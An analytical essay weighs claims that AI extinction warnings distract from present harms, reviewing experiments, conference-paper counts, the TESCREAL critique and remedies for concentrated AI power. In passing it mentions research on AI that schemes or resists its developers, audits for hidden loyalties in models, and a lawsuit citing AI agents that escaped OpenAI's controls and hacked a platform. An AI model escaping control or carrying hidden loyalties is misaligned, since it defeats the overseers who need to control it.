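*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read five about AI's immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the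 New York Times so that the groups would read different content in the same tone.

Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. If the distraction claim were right, people who had just read about catastrophe should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of catastrophe headlines | Adjusted p-value |
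|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-values are adjusted for the number of hypotheses the researchers tested, and by convention a value below 0.05 means that chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Only one effect in the table is below that threshold, and it goes against the distraction claim, since reading about catastrophe made people think AI more capable of causing immediate harm. As expected, the headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale.

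Only the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment supports the critics. It is the largest effect in the table and narrowly misses the significance threshold. But it did not recur in the third experiment, where a rough calculation from the unadjusted p-value gives a range of about −0.2 to +0.4 for the true effect. The second experiment was also the only one with British participants, so the headlines may have distracted Britons but not Americans.

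These experiments are good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make people stop caring about bias or job losses, but they cannot show much about choices where the two kinds of danger compete for attention or money. Participants could rate both dangers nine out of ten, whereas an editor has limited space and a minister has a limited budget. Participants also read five headlines once, while the public has heard such warnings for years. In the University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that talking about long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones, which is a more careful claim than the article's title.

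### Research agendas

Researchers do have to choose, since time they spend working on one problem is not available for another. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. They counted a paper as safety if it was mainly about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and as ethics if it was mainly about harms to people and groups, such as discrimination or loss of privacy. The table gives their counts, with percentages of all papers accepted that year.

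| Papers | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9 times |
| AI safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) | 38 times |
| AI ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) | 3.8 times |
| AI ethics with a focus on race | 17 (0.2%) | 69 (0.3%) | 4.1 times |

Research on safety overtook research on ethics in 2025, but research on ethics and on race still grew faster than the conferences themselves. Safety and ethics together rose from about 5 to 12 per cent of all papers, so the share of papers on other topics fell.

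The evidence is less reassuring at the seven conferences on machine learning and language, where most AI researchers publish. Silva and Oduro report that ethics fell to 4.2 per cent of papers there in 2025. Their other figures suggest that it was about 3 per cent in 2020, so its share seems to have risen and then fallen back while safety research grew rapidly. Distraction could produce this pattern, but a surge of papers on any other subject would have had the same effect on the percentage. Nobody can observe how much ethics research there would have been without warnings of catastrophe.

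Silva and Oduro found that only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. In six of those, it is only an attribute in a dataset, and none of the eight names Black communities. They connect this to Wynter's argument that Western thinkers mistook one kind of person for all of humanity.

Their definitions produce part of this result. Under their rules, a paper on social bias in language models counts as ethics unless it treats the bias mainly as a safety problem of advanced models. This excludes most papers about race and chatbots from the safety category before the count begins. Silva and Oduro admit that the classification of race research as ethics is "partly true by construction". The count of 8, which they treat as independent of the classification, also depends on it, because the rules determine which papers are in the 2,182.

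Better evidence is the language of the 254 papers that focus on race, whatever their category. Only three describe racial harm in terms of safety. Several of the others found that filters for toxic language, or training meant to align a model, harmed people who write in African American English. A safety measure that silences some users fails by its own standard, so safety researchers have a reason to study these harms even if they care only about whether their methods work.

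The models read only titles and abstracts, so the counts measure what researchers chose to highlight there. A safety paper that tests for racial bias but mentions it only in the body would be counted as not mentioning race. Many papers, such as one on how a model does arithmetic, have no reason to mention race. Even among ethics papers, about nine in ten abstracts do not mention it.

The classification seems reliable enough for the main findings. A second language model agreed with the main one on 98 per cent of decisions about which papers to keep for closer reading, and almost always on whether an abstract named Black communities. The models agreed less often on whether safety or ethics was a real aim of a paper or a side remark. One of the two authors judged 131 disagreements and sided with the main model in 73 per cent of them, but nobody checked for mistakes that both models might have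 made. Errors of this size could change the totals somewhat, but they could not produce a 38-fold increase.

However, very little of the new safety research is about catastrophe. Work on controlling AI that resists its developers, on scheming, on dangerous capabilities and on biological weapons comes to 28 papers, or 1.3 per cent. Almost three quarters of the safety papers are about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training. Companies need this work to sell a chatbot that behaves as intended, so the boom in safety papers may owe more to the success of ChatGPT than to warnings. Silva and Oduro's list of 19 safety topics does not include concentrated power. The nearest heading, "Participation & Power", is under ethics.

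The measured growth of safety research also depends on how researchers define safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, use a broader definition that includes making ordinary models robust and explainable. Silva and Oduro classed only 27 per cent of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers as safety.

Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from twelve conferences and found that 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. Only 16.9 per cent of pairings of a safety author with an ethics author were connected by five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with the 21.5 per cent expected if the safety and ethics labels were assigned at random.

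The gap between the two fields is real but smaller than Roytburg and Miller make it sound. They stress that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between the fields. But the figure was still 53 per cent when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of this concentration arises because a few people in any discipline have many co-authors. They also found that 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both fields, and they point out that people can read and influence one another without writing together.

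Separation between AI ethics and AI safety research does not show that one distracts from the other, because the two groups may draw on different funders and students. A direct test would follow researchers and grants over time to see how many moved from ethics to safety and how many came from elsewhere.

### Political influence

Critics also argue that safety researchers have gained the power to decide what counts as a danger. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes the editors of a 2024 special issue of the journal *First Monday*, who write that "shaping discourse about the AI industry is itself a form of power". Bachrach and Baratz's point about agendas applies here. If ministers hear about AI only from people who fear extinction, a law on biased hiring software never comes up for discussion, so nobody has to argue against it.

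Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, gave an early example of how funding might shift away from present harms. AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on the most general AI models. Lazar and Nelson thought purely technical research was inadequate and only a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies people and institutions as well as software, could limit the dangers.

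Technology companies were laying off staff of all kinds at the time, so they might have cut these teams anyway. To show that warnings of catastrophe were a distraction, someone would have to trace where the savings went. Lazar and Nelson also wanted to limit both "current and potential dangers", so they were not asking anyone to ignore the future. People who worry about concentrated power have good reason to agree with them, because making a model obey its owner does not settle who the owner should be.

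Part of the argument is about what "AI safety" means. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find that the way people in the field talk conflicts with the simple view that research counts as AI safety whenever it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. On that view, a study of racist hiring software would be safety research. Silva and Oduro see practical consequences in the safety frameworks of the leading AI companies, which set out what a company will do if a model becomes too dangerous. Most of these cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but have no trigger for discrimination, though Nvidia's and Cohere's are exceptions. A company could answer that discrimination is already illegal in many countries, while no law specified what it should do about a chatbot that could help someone make a biological weapon. That is a fair reason for a separate framework, but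 only where discrimination laws are enforced.

The record of governments is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 covered both catastrophic risks and discrimination. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. The paper itself argues that neither side pays enough attention to the global South. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which was a loss for both sides and had little to do with warnings of extinction.

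Britain fits the distraction claim better. In February 2025 its government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would focus on serious risks and not on bias, so present discrimination did lose a place on the agenda. But ministers justified the change mainly by national security and crime, including fraud and child abuse, which are present harms too.

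### The culture of AI safety

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) explains how the AI safety community became influential. It describes the community as an "epistemic community", whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge. The community grew through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. The paper describes an imagined student who joins a campus society, reads books about superintelligence, takes a job building language models, and then realises that the same community is shaping what journalists and governments think. Funding also helped the community gain influence, including large grants in 2022 from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange collapsed that year.

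Their account explains how the community could influence governments, but it doesn't show whether anyone else lost influence as a result. AI ethics has its own conferences, institutes and foundations. And a belief isn't false just because people learned it at a student society.

If ten forecasters read the same forum and one another's predictions, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten who worked separately. 80,000 Hours, which published Hadshar's article, gives career advice of the kind that Ahmed and colleagues describe, so its readers, staff and favourite experts may have influenced one another for years. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* concedes that researchers who built their own intellectual world escaped academia's baggage but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Outsiders can still check the main argument about concentrated power, because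 it depends on strikes, armies and taxes, which historians and economists have long studied.

### Eugenics and the TESCREAL ideologies

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a more hostile argument about the community's origins. They argue that companies' goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost any intellectual task, comes from a group of ideologies they call TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to improve human bodies and minds, effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and longtermists give great moral weight to the far future.

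*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises Gebru and Torres's argument that twentieth-century eugenicists, who wanted to improve the "human stock" by controlling who had children, also developed transhumanism. On their account, the other ideologies in the bundle are closely connected to transhumanism, share many members, and promise either utopia or doom. Gebru and Torres find the old discriminatory attitudes in the newer movements. They quote leading figures and point to a preoccupation with IQ and to support for Charles Murray, a writer known for his claims about race and intelligence.

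An idea's origins are weak evidence about whether it is right. Prominent eugenicists also led the campaign for birth control, but that is not a reason to ban it. The statements by leading figures matter more, because someone who ranks people by intelligence may care less about harm to those ranked low. These statements could help explain why safety researchers neglect race, as Silva and Oduro believe. But the conference papers are also consistent with a more ordinary explanation, which is that researchers write for the conferences their colleagues attend, and most research on race appears elsewhere.

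The TESCREAL label also covers people with opposite aims, including billionaires who are building AGI as fast as they can and researchers who want to ban it. Torres has replied that the two camps' visions of the future are "more or less identical", according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded. Their visions may be that similar, but whether someone wants to build AGI quickly or ban it still matters a great deal to everyone else.

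Gebru and Torres have a better argument that does not depend on eugenics. Engineers can test a braking system because its purpose is clear, but nobody can write a complete set of tests for a system that is supposed to do anything. They conclude that developers should build systems with defined purposes instead. Many safety researchers share this worry about testing, and some draw the same conclusion. Gebru and Torres also say that the language of safety helps companies "centralize power" and evade accountability, a concern close to that of people who warn of AI-enabled power concentration.

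### Structural power-seeking

Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, made a similar criticism from inside the safety community in 2024. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, he argued that the community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. They raise a lot of money, seek influence in governments and companies, give jobs and grants to people who share their concerns, recruit students, and try to keep some research and models secret. Ngo thinks they do this more than most advocacy groups because they care so much about results, feel great urgency and concentrate on elites.

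He does not measure this, and a trade association or a large church would do most of the same things. But one of his examples, that safety advocates helped found three leading AI companies, is hard to match in other movements. Environmentalists, for instance, did not found three of the largest oil companies. If some founders started their AI companies because they feared what others would build, then warnings of catastrophe have directly helped to concentrate power. This is a more serious criticism than the charge of distraction, because it would hold even if every present harm received the attention it deserved.

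Ngo expected a backlash. To limit this, he recommended informing the public and creating mechanisms to keep power from becoming too concentrated, since other people are less likely to see these as a bid for power. A later commenter objected that he had underestimated American polarisation, which would divide voters over AI however cooperative safety advocates were. People may also be wrong about what counts as a bid for power. For example, someone could try to prevent a coup by proposing that only a few vetted officials have access to the most capable models, which would give those officials a great deal of power. Other rules meant to prevent coups, such as licences, may favour large firms.

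### Do the warnings serve AI companies?

*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) argues that companies benefit from the fear of AI. Sociologists use "moral panic" for an exaggerated public fear, typically one that officials and the press stir up against a marginal group. Alarm about AI, they say, is spread mainly by the chief executives and scientists of the companies that make it, and by their investors. Announcing that a product could destroy civilisation advertises how powerful it is. The same executives then ask for capital, subsidised energy and looser environmental rules so that they can build it before China does. Meanwhile, attention moves away from what the companies are doing now.

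Talk of AGI can have a commercial purpose. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites a report that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can make $100 billion in profits. But Luccioni and LaCroix believe that protests against AI also help the companies, because the protests treat AI as a single, powerful thing. If boasts, warnings and protests all raise a company's value, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory.

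The Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement accuses the company of racing to be first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. It says that Anthropic uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, and calls for people to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers also accuse Anthropic of dropping its unilateral commitments to pause and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

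The signatories come from almost every side of this debate. They include Nate Soares and Max Tegmark, who have warned of extinction for years, and Torres, who considers their movement descended from eugenics. Other signatories include Simone Browne, who studies the surveillance of Black people, Rumman Chowdhury, known for her work in AI ethics, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed up AI development.

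The Center for AI Safety published the best-known warning of extinction in 2023, and several heads of AI companies signed it. Three years later, the Center tried to embarrass one of those companies, Anthropic, in front of its investors. This counts against the idea that warnings of catastrophe are mainly the companies' marketing. A few signatories run or have founded other AI companies and might gain from Anthropic's troubles, but most of the philosophers and mathematicians on the list have no such interest.

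The statement also supports part of the critics' case, because its signatories accept that a company can use a reputation for safety to raise money and gain power. Gebru and Torres had said much the same. Anthropic has long defended itself by arguing that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the front. That argument may be sincere, and may even be right, but an insincere company could make it too.

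Warnings of disaster from Anthropic's leaders did not deter investors. The company raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest public offering ever, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Luccioni and LaCroix would expect this, but it could also have happened because investors looked at Anthropic's sales and ignored the warnings. Now that the shares trade every day, economists can check whether their price tends to rise when the company's leaders give such warnings.

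### Warnings about concentrated power

Most of this criticism targets warnings about rogue AI, and some of it does not apply to warnings about concentrated power. For example, Luccioni and LaCroix argue that describing AI as an independent agent shifts responsibility away from the companies behind it. But someone who warns that a president or chief executive could use AI to take control is holding a person responsible.

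Warnings about extinction can also make present injustice look trivial. Silva and Oduro quote Tegmark as saying that once everyone is extinct, all other issues "cease to even matter". That reasoning does not apply to a permanent oligarchy, because people would still be alive under it. Racism and poverty would matter even more, since nobody could vote or strike against them.

The sums involved are also small. Hadshar knew of only one public grant programme, worth $4 million. Nobody has shown that all of this money was diverted from research on discrimination, and even if it had been, the loss would have been modest.

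In one respect, though, a warning about concentrated power is more useful to an AI company than a warning about rogue AI. If nobody can control a superintelligent system, it is dangerous whoever builds it, which is a reason for nobody to build it. But if the danger is that the wrong people will control it, each company and government has a reason to build it first. Amodei's wish to keep advanced chips out of China follows this logic. According to the notes to the podcast episode *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed thinks hostility to China is behind much of the safety community's sense of urgency. Ahmed's explanation fits a company that says it must win the race so that power doesn't end up in worse hands, but not the safety advocates who want every country to stop.

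The warnings could also distract people by making the present look acceptable. Hadshar does not think it is, but she argues for acting now on the grounds that power is still fairly dispersed. That is true of the world as a whole, but it does not help a Boxtown resident who could not stop xAI's turbines. A funder who reserved all its money for preventing extreme concentration would have none for that resident, even though a company that can ignore its neighbours today is an early example of what the funder fears.

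## Do the two views call for different remedies?

A remedy that takes power from an AI company has to give it to someone else. *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust* (Balch 2024) uses the sociologist Erik Olin Wright's distinction between three kinds of power: state power comes from making and enforcing rules, economic power from controlling resources, and social power from getting people to act together voluntarily. Balch thinks economic power dominates the development and use of algorithms, and he wants social power to dominate instead. But many remedies for corporate power strengthen the state, which may suit a critic of Microsoft and alarm someone who fears a presidential coup.

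### What the risk researchers propose

Hadshar suggests that developers train AI to follow the law. A robot soldier trained this way might refuse to arrest opposition leaders without a warrant, even on the president's orders, as some human soldiers would. But it would offer no protection from a ruler who could change the law or choose the judges, and it would enforce unjust laws. After 1850, American law required federal officials to return people who had escaped from slavery. Some northern juries refused to convict those who helped the fugitives, but law-following machines would have sent the fugitives back.

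Auditors could look for loyalties hidden in a model, and tighter security inside AI companies would make them harder to plant. But an audit for hidden loyalties would not flag a system that openly serves its owner, and most of what the critics object to is open. The AI Now Institute adds that audits have often strengthened the leading companies. It prefers simple bans. A ban on secret loyalties would achieve little unless somebody looked for them, but the institute also wants independent testing.

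Hadshar also wants companies to share their best models widely when this is safe, and otherwise with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and auditors. People resisting a coup might then have AI as good as the plotters'. A critic would ask who can withdraw this access, since a company could stop renting its model to a trade union, for example.

The two sides agree most about transparency. Hadshar wants companies to disclose what their models can do and how they use them, and the AI Now Institute wants them to publish details of their training data. Disclosure rules could help a legislature that suspects a company of hiding a powerful model, and similar rules for utilities could help households in Georgia that pay for data centres under confidential contracts. Hadshar's proposal to protect whistleblowers would work best before companies automate most of their staff, because afterwards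 few people would be left to report anything.

### What the critics propose

Much of the AI Now Institute's programme consists of bans. It would bar companies from using AI to detect emotions, deny health insurance claims or replace public school teachers, and from using surveillance data to set wages or prices. Companies would have to prove that their systems worked and did no harm. Regulators could make a company delete any model it had trained on improperly obtained data, as the US Federal Trade Commission has already done in a few cases. Repeat offenders could not sell AI to the government, but that penalty would be hard to impose on xAI while the Pentagon considers Grok one of only four suitable proprietary models.

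The institute also puts a lot of hope in trade unions. Nurses at Kaiser Permanente, an American health care company, stopped it from introducing software that underestimated how sick patients were. In Pennsylvania, a union won a worker board to oversee the state government's use of generative AI. These workers used the leverage that Hadshar expects automation to remove, so unions would need to win rules that could last without the threat of a strike.

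Researchers at AI companies may keep their leverage longest, but the institute describes union membership in the technology industry as negligible. Unionising these researchers would also serve Hadshar's aims, because a union could protect a whole team that refused to build a system with a secret loyalty, whereas a whistleblower law protects one employee who speaks out.

On antitrust, the institute suggests banning the largest cloud companies from investing in or partnering with competing AI start-ups. This would also serve the risk researchers' aim of making it less likely that one company has the best AI to itself. But the ban would not stop ten independent companies from each selling systems that replace workers, and competition law does not limit how military leaders use AI.

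Timcke (2025), in *AI, Inequality, and Democratic Backsliding*, wants governments to tax hiring and software purchases equally. Suppose a clerk costs $50,000 plus $7,500 in payroll tax, and software that does the same work costs $54,000 with no tax. The employer saves money by choosing the software, although it costs more before tax. Equal taxes would save the clerk's job, but not if the software's price fell to $5,000.

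### Collective bargaining over data

Information costs almost nothing to copy, so in a competitive market its price falls towards zero. Authors have still been able to earn a living, partly because of copyright and partly because it has been hard to extract useful insights from large amounts of text. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues that AI weakens both protections.

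If everyone can use AI to analyse public information, the people with the capital to act on it will profit most. Investors will then do better by pooling their money and letting a few people or AI systems decide how to use it. Larger pools earn more and attract more money. Vincent and colleagues call the extreme outcome a "capital singularity", in which wealth, information and market power belong to very few actors or even one. They expect the winner to be dangerous because it would have had to put safety aside to beat its rivals.

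One proposed remedy is for people who produce information to bargain as a group. Suppose fifty newspapers each ask an AI company for $2 million a year. The company can refuse any one of them, because the other 49 cover much the same events. If all fifty negotiate through one organisation, the company could lose most of its current news by refusing. The organisation could demand payment, limits on how the company uses the articles, and reports on that use.

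For this to work, the newspapers must be able to stop the company from copying their articles without permission. They also need to estimate how much the articles improve a model, so that they know what to charge. Because competitors who set a price together may break antitrust law, Vincent and colleagues want governments to declare such groups legal.

The capital singularity is a prediction from economic theory, and Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that it has been an open question whether larger pools of capital earn higher returns. Collective bargaining might be worthwhile even if the singularity never happens, since writers and artists have little power individually. Timcke's proposal to give people property rights over their data would probably also need something like collective bargaining, because a company can easily replace one person's posts.

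But bargaining over data, like a strike, works only while the other side needs something. An AI company may already have the newspapers' archives, and its models might learn to produce their own training data. Vincent and colleagues reply that models will be worse without new information from people who want to provide it. They also doubt that regulation alone can succeed, because AI companies have so much political influence. But the companies could also use that influence to block the change in antitrust law.

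| Remedy | Power it checks | Power it leaves alone | Power it might increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI trained to follow the law | Leaders who give illegal orders | Leaders who can change the law | Legislators and judges |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Insiders who tamper with models | Owners whose AI openly serves them | Auditors, and firms that can afford audits |
| Wider access to the best models | Groups with exclusive access | Companies that own the models | People who would misuse them |
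| Transparency and whistleblower protection | Leaders who act in secret | Leaders who can ignore criticism | Rivals who learn from disclosures |
| Bans on harmful uses | Employers, insurers and others who use AI on people | Owners who profit from permitted uses | Regulators |
| Worker organising | Employers who need workers | Owners who do not | Workers who are hardest to replace |
| Antitrust | Dominant companies | States, and owners as a class | Foreign competitors |
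| Public ownership | Private shareholders | Officials who manage the shares | The government |
| Redistribution through taxes | Owners' wealth | Owners' control of AI | Officials who decide on payments |
| Collective bargaining over data | Companies that need new human data | Companies that do not | Large publishers and data organisations |

### Licensing or open weights

Under a licensing system, developers would need the government's permission to train or release powerful models. This could keep a terrorist from downloading a model that helps make a biological weapon. Publishing a model's weights limits a different kind of power by preventing any company or ruler from monopolising the model.

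In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski argues that a few companies are starting to decide, in the name of safety, who may do advanced research. He criticises an Anthropic policy that could have silently worsened the answers given to users who seemed to be training competing AI. Anthropic dropped the policy after complaints. Konwinski proposes a "research commons", in which scientists from many institutions would share very large computers. He does not want openness at all costs, and he concedes that the commons could not match the biggest companies' budgets.

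Licences also favour those companies. A licence that cost $10 million to obtain would add 1 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion model but triple the cost of a $5 million one. A government could exempt cheap models, but they are improving quickly. The best open-weight model was six or seven months behind the best closed ones on cybersecurity, so a licence that applied only to closed models might delay the spread of a dangerous ability by about half a year.

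Open weights do less for equality than they seem to, because running a million copies of a free model takes as many computers as running a million copies of an expensive one. Developers also cannot recall open weights once they are released. Licensing seems justified for models that could help people commit mass murder, provided it covers open models too, but licensing a model that writes advertisements would mostly protect established companies from competition.

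### One national project or many firms

In Hadshar's fictional scenario, the American government merges all the country's advanced AI development into one secret project because it fears China. Merging real companies this way could make safety tests less rushed and misuse less likely, but whoever controlled the project would have better AI than anyone who might want to stop them.

Whether five competing companies are safer than one national project depends on how well competitors could resist a power grab. Suppose each AI project has a 5 per cent chance of coming under the control of someone who tries to seize power. With one national project, the chance of an attempt is 5 per cent, and an attempt would probably succeed. With five companies, the chance of at least one attempt is about 23 per cent (1 − 0.95⁵). The five companies are therefore safer only if almost four in five such attempts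 fail.

That might be realistic while the leading companies are only months apart, but not if one suddenly moved years ahead. The 5 per cent may also be too low for a national project, because a president would already have authority over it. Hadshar's suggestions include writing government contracts that keep any one party from gaining too much influence, and building data centres in other democracies. A single American project would do nothing for data labellers in Nairobi, who would still have no vote on how it used AI.

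### Public ownership and the power of the state

On 18 June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to take half the stock of the largest American AI companies for a public fund. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a commission would use the fund's votes to block company decisions that hurt the public. The fund would start with about $7 trillion, and a 5 per cent annual dividend would pay every American just over $1,000. In a June survey, about seven in ten Americans supported the stock transfer (Schena, 2026).

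The fund would fall far short of replacing wages. Its dividend would be $350 billion a year, while American employees earn roughly $15 trillion. To match that at the same payout rate, the fund would need about $300 trillion, more than forty times its initial size. AI companies might become that valuable if their machines did most of the work, but the public would then depend on officials to keep paying the dividend.

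Hadshar warns that government oversight can make it harder for a company to seize power and easier for an official to do so. The bill offers some protection against the second risk, because the president could nominate commissioners only from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would have to confirm them. These checks would provide little protection if one party controlled Congress and obeyed the president.

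Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, worry about nearly the opposite: that the companies would capture the government. (This Sanders is Nathan, a data scientist, not the senator.) If public income rose with the price of AI stock, officials would have a reason to weaken regulations and tolerate bad treatment of workers. They argue that Norway's dependence on oil companies has held back its action on climate change.

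They would separate the money from the control by taxing AI companies' energy use and having public institutions build competing models. Switzerland has built one, Apertus, but it performs much worse than the leading companies' models. This approach puts less power in one office than the senator's fund would, which makes it safer if a future president wants to abuse that power. But it also gives the public less say over the most powerful systems. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues instead for a public stake of more than half, which would make it even more important to limit what the government could do with the companies.

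### Proposals to stop or limit advanced AI

Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have also proposed to ban superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines it to include AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and AI that could plan and carry out the overthrow of the US government. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to twenty years.

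This could preserve more of workers' leverage than anything in the table, because owners would still need people for whatever AI was not allowed to do. It would not stop weaker AI from replacing workers in many jobs, and it would leave existing fortunes intact. The new department would monitor the most capable systems at every stage, which could give a few officials unusual knowledge of how to misuse them. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, objects that a ban would give up both medical breakthroughs and lower prices.

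The bill has not moved since it went to a Senate committee in September. Gioino (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that Sanders plans to bring it back in January, when Democrats will control both chambers of Congress. President Trump could still veto it, and he has said that whoever wins the race to superintelligence wins, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

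Public Citizen and three other non-profits are trying to stop frontier AI development through the courts. On 12 November they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco under California's unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with AI agents that escaped OpenAI's controls in July and hacked another company's platform. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), no court had ruled and no defendant had responded by the next day. A victory would restrain some of the most powerful AI companies, but Chinese developers could carry on.

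One of the plaintiffs, the Alliance for Secure AI, had declined to endorse the Sanders and Casar bill in September and called for a "more measured approach".

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed limits on AI capabilities. If every developer kept to the same limit, slower companies could catch up, which would reduce the danger of one pulling far ahead. But a capability limit would not itself restrict how much AI's owners can earn or control.

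In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) call instead for popular resistance to concentrated wealth. They dismiss much of the talk of superintelligence as marketing, and want taxes on AI computing, state regulation and public funding of election campaigns. They also doubt that opposing data centres is enough. When officials in Saline, a Michigan township of 3,000 people, rejected a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle, the developers sued and forced a settlement that let them build it.

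Their essay is a call to action, not draft legislation, but voters have since shown some willingness to resist. Giella (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* that in November they passed 46 of 47 ballot measures restricting data centres. Such measures may protect a town's air and electricity bills, but they would do little to stop a president who commanded an army of obedient robots. Public campaign funding would also do little if that president had stopped holding elections.

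### Would the remedies change racial or gendered power?

Most of the risk researchers' remedies could succeed completely and leave racial and gendered power unchanged. A model with no hidden loyalties can still be biased against people because of their dialect. Access to that model would not reduce air pollution in Boxtown, and ten competing AI companies could all have male chief executives. Auditors who test for hidden loyalties could also test for racial bias, but only if somebody asked them to. Pennsylvania's agreement with its public workers does require monitoring for discrimination.

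Some of the critics' remedies are more direct. A ban on sexually explicit fake images would reduce a form of power that men have over women, even if the same few companies still dominated AI. The ban would be harder to enforce on open-weight models than on closed ones.

Unions can help or harm, depending on whom they organise. African data labellers have begun to form associations, and a union that raised their pay would narrow a gap that empire helped to create. But male unions once kept women out of skilled trades, and Black women at General Motors lost their jobs in layoffs by seniority, which unions have often defended. Collective bargaining over data could also favour people already well off. If AI companies paid everyone whose writing they had used, a lot of the money would go to the mostly young, white, male Americans who wrote much of the early training data. Collective power over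 data can work differently, as it does where Māori groups control their own language data.

The senator's wealth fund would do more for racial equality than its wording suggests. Black Americans are about 14 per cent of the population, so equal payments would give them about $49 billion of the $350 billion annual dividend. If the same money went to private shareholders in proportion to today's wealth, Black households would get about $10.5 billion. Payments to individuals would also give a wife an income that did not depend on her husband. But they would not give her more say over AI than a private shareholder's wife has now, and she might still do most of the housework.
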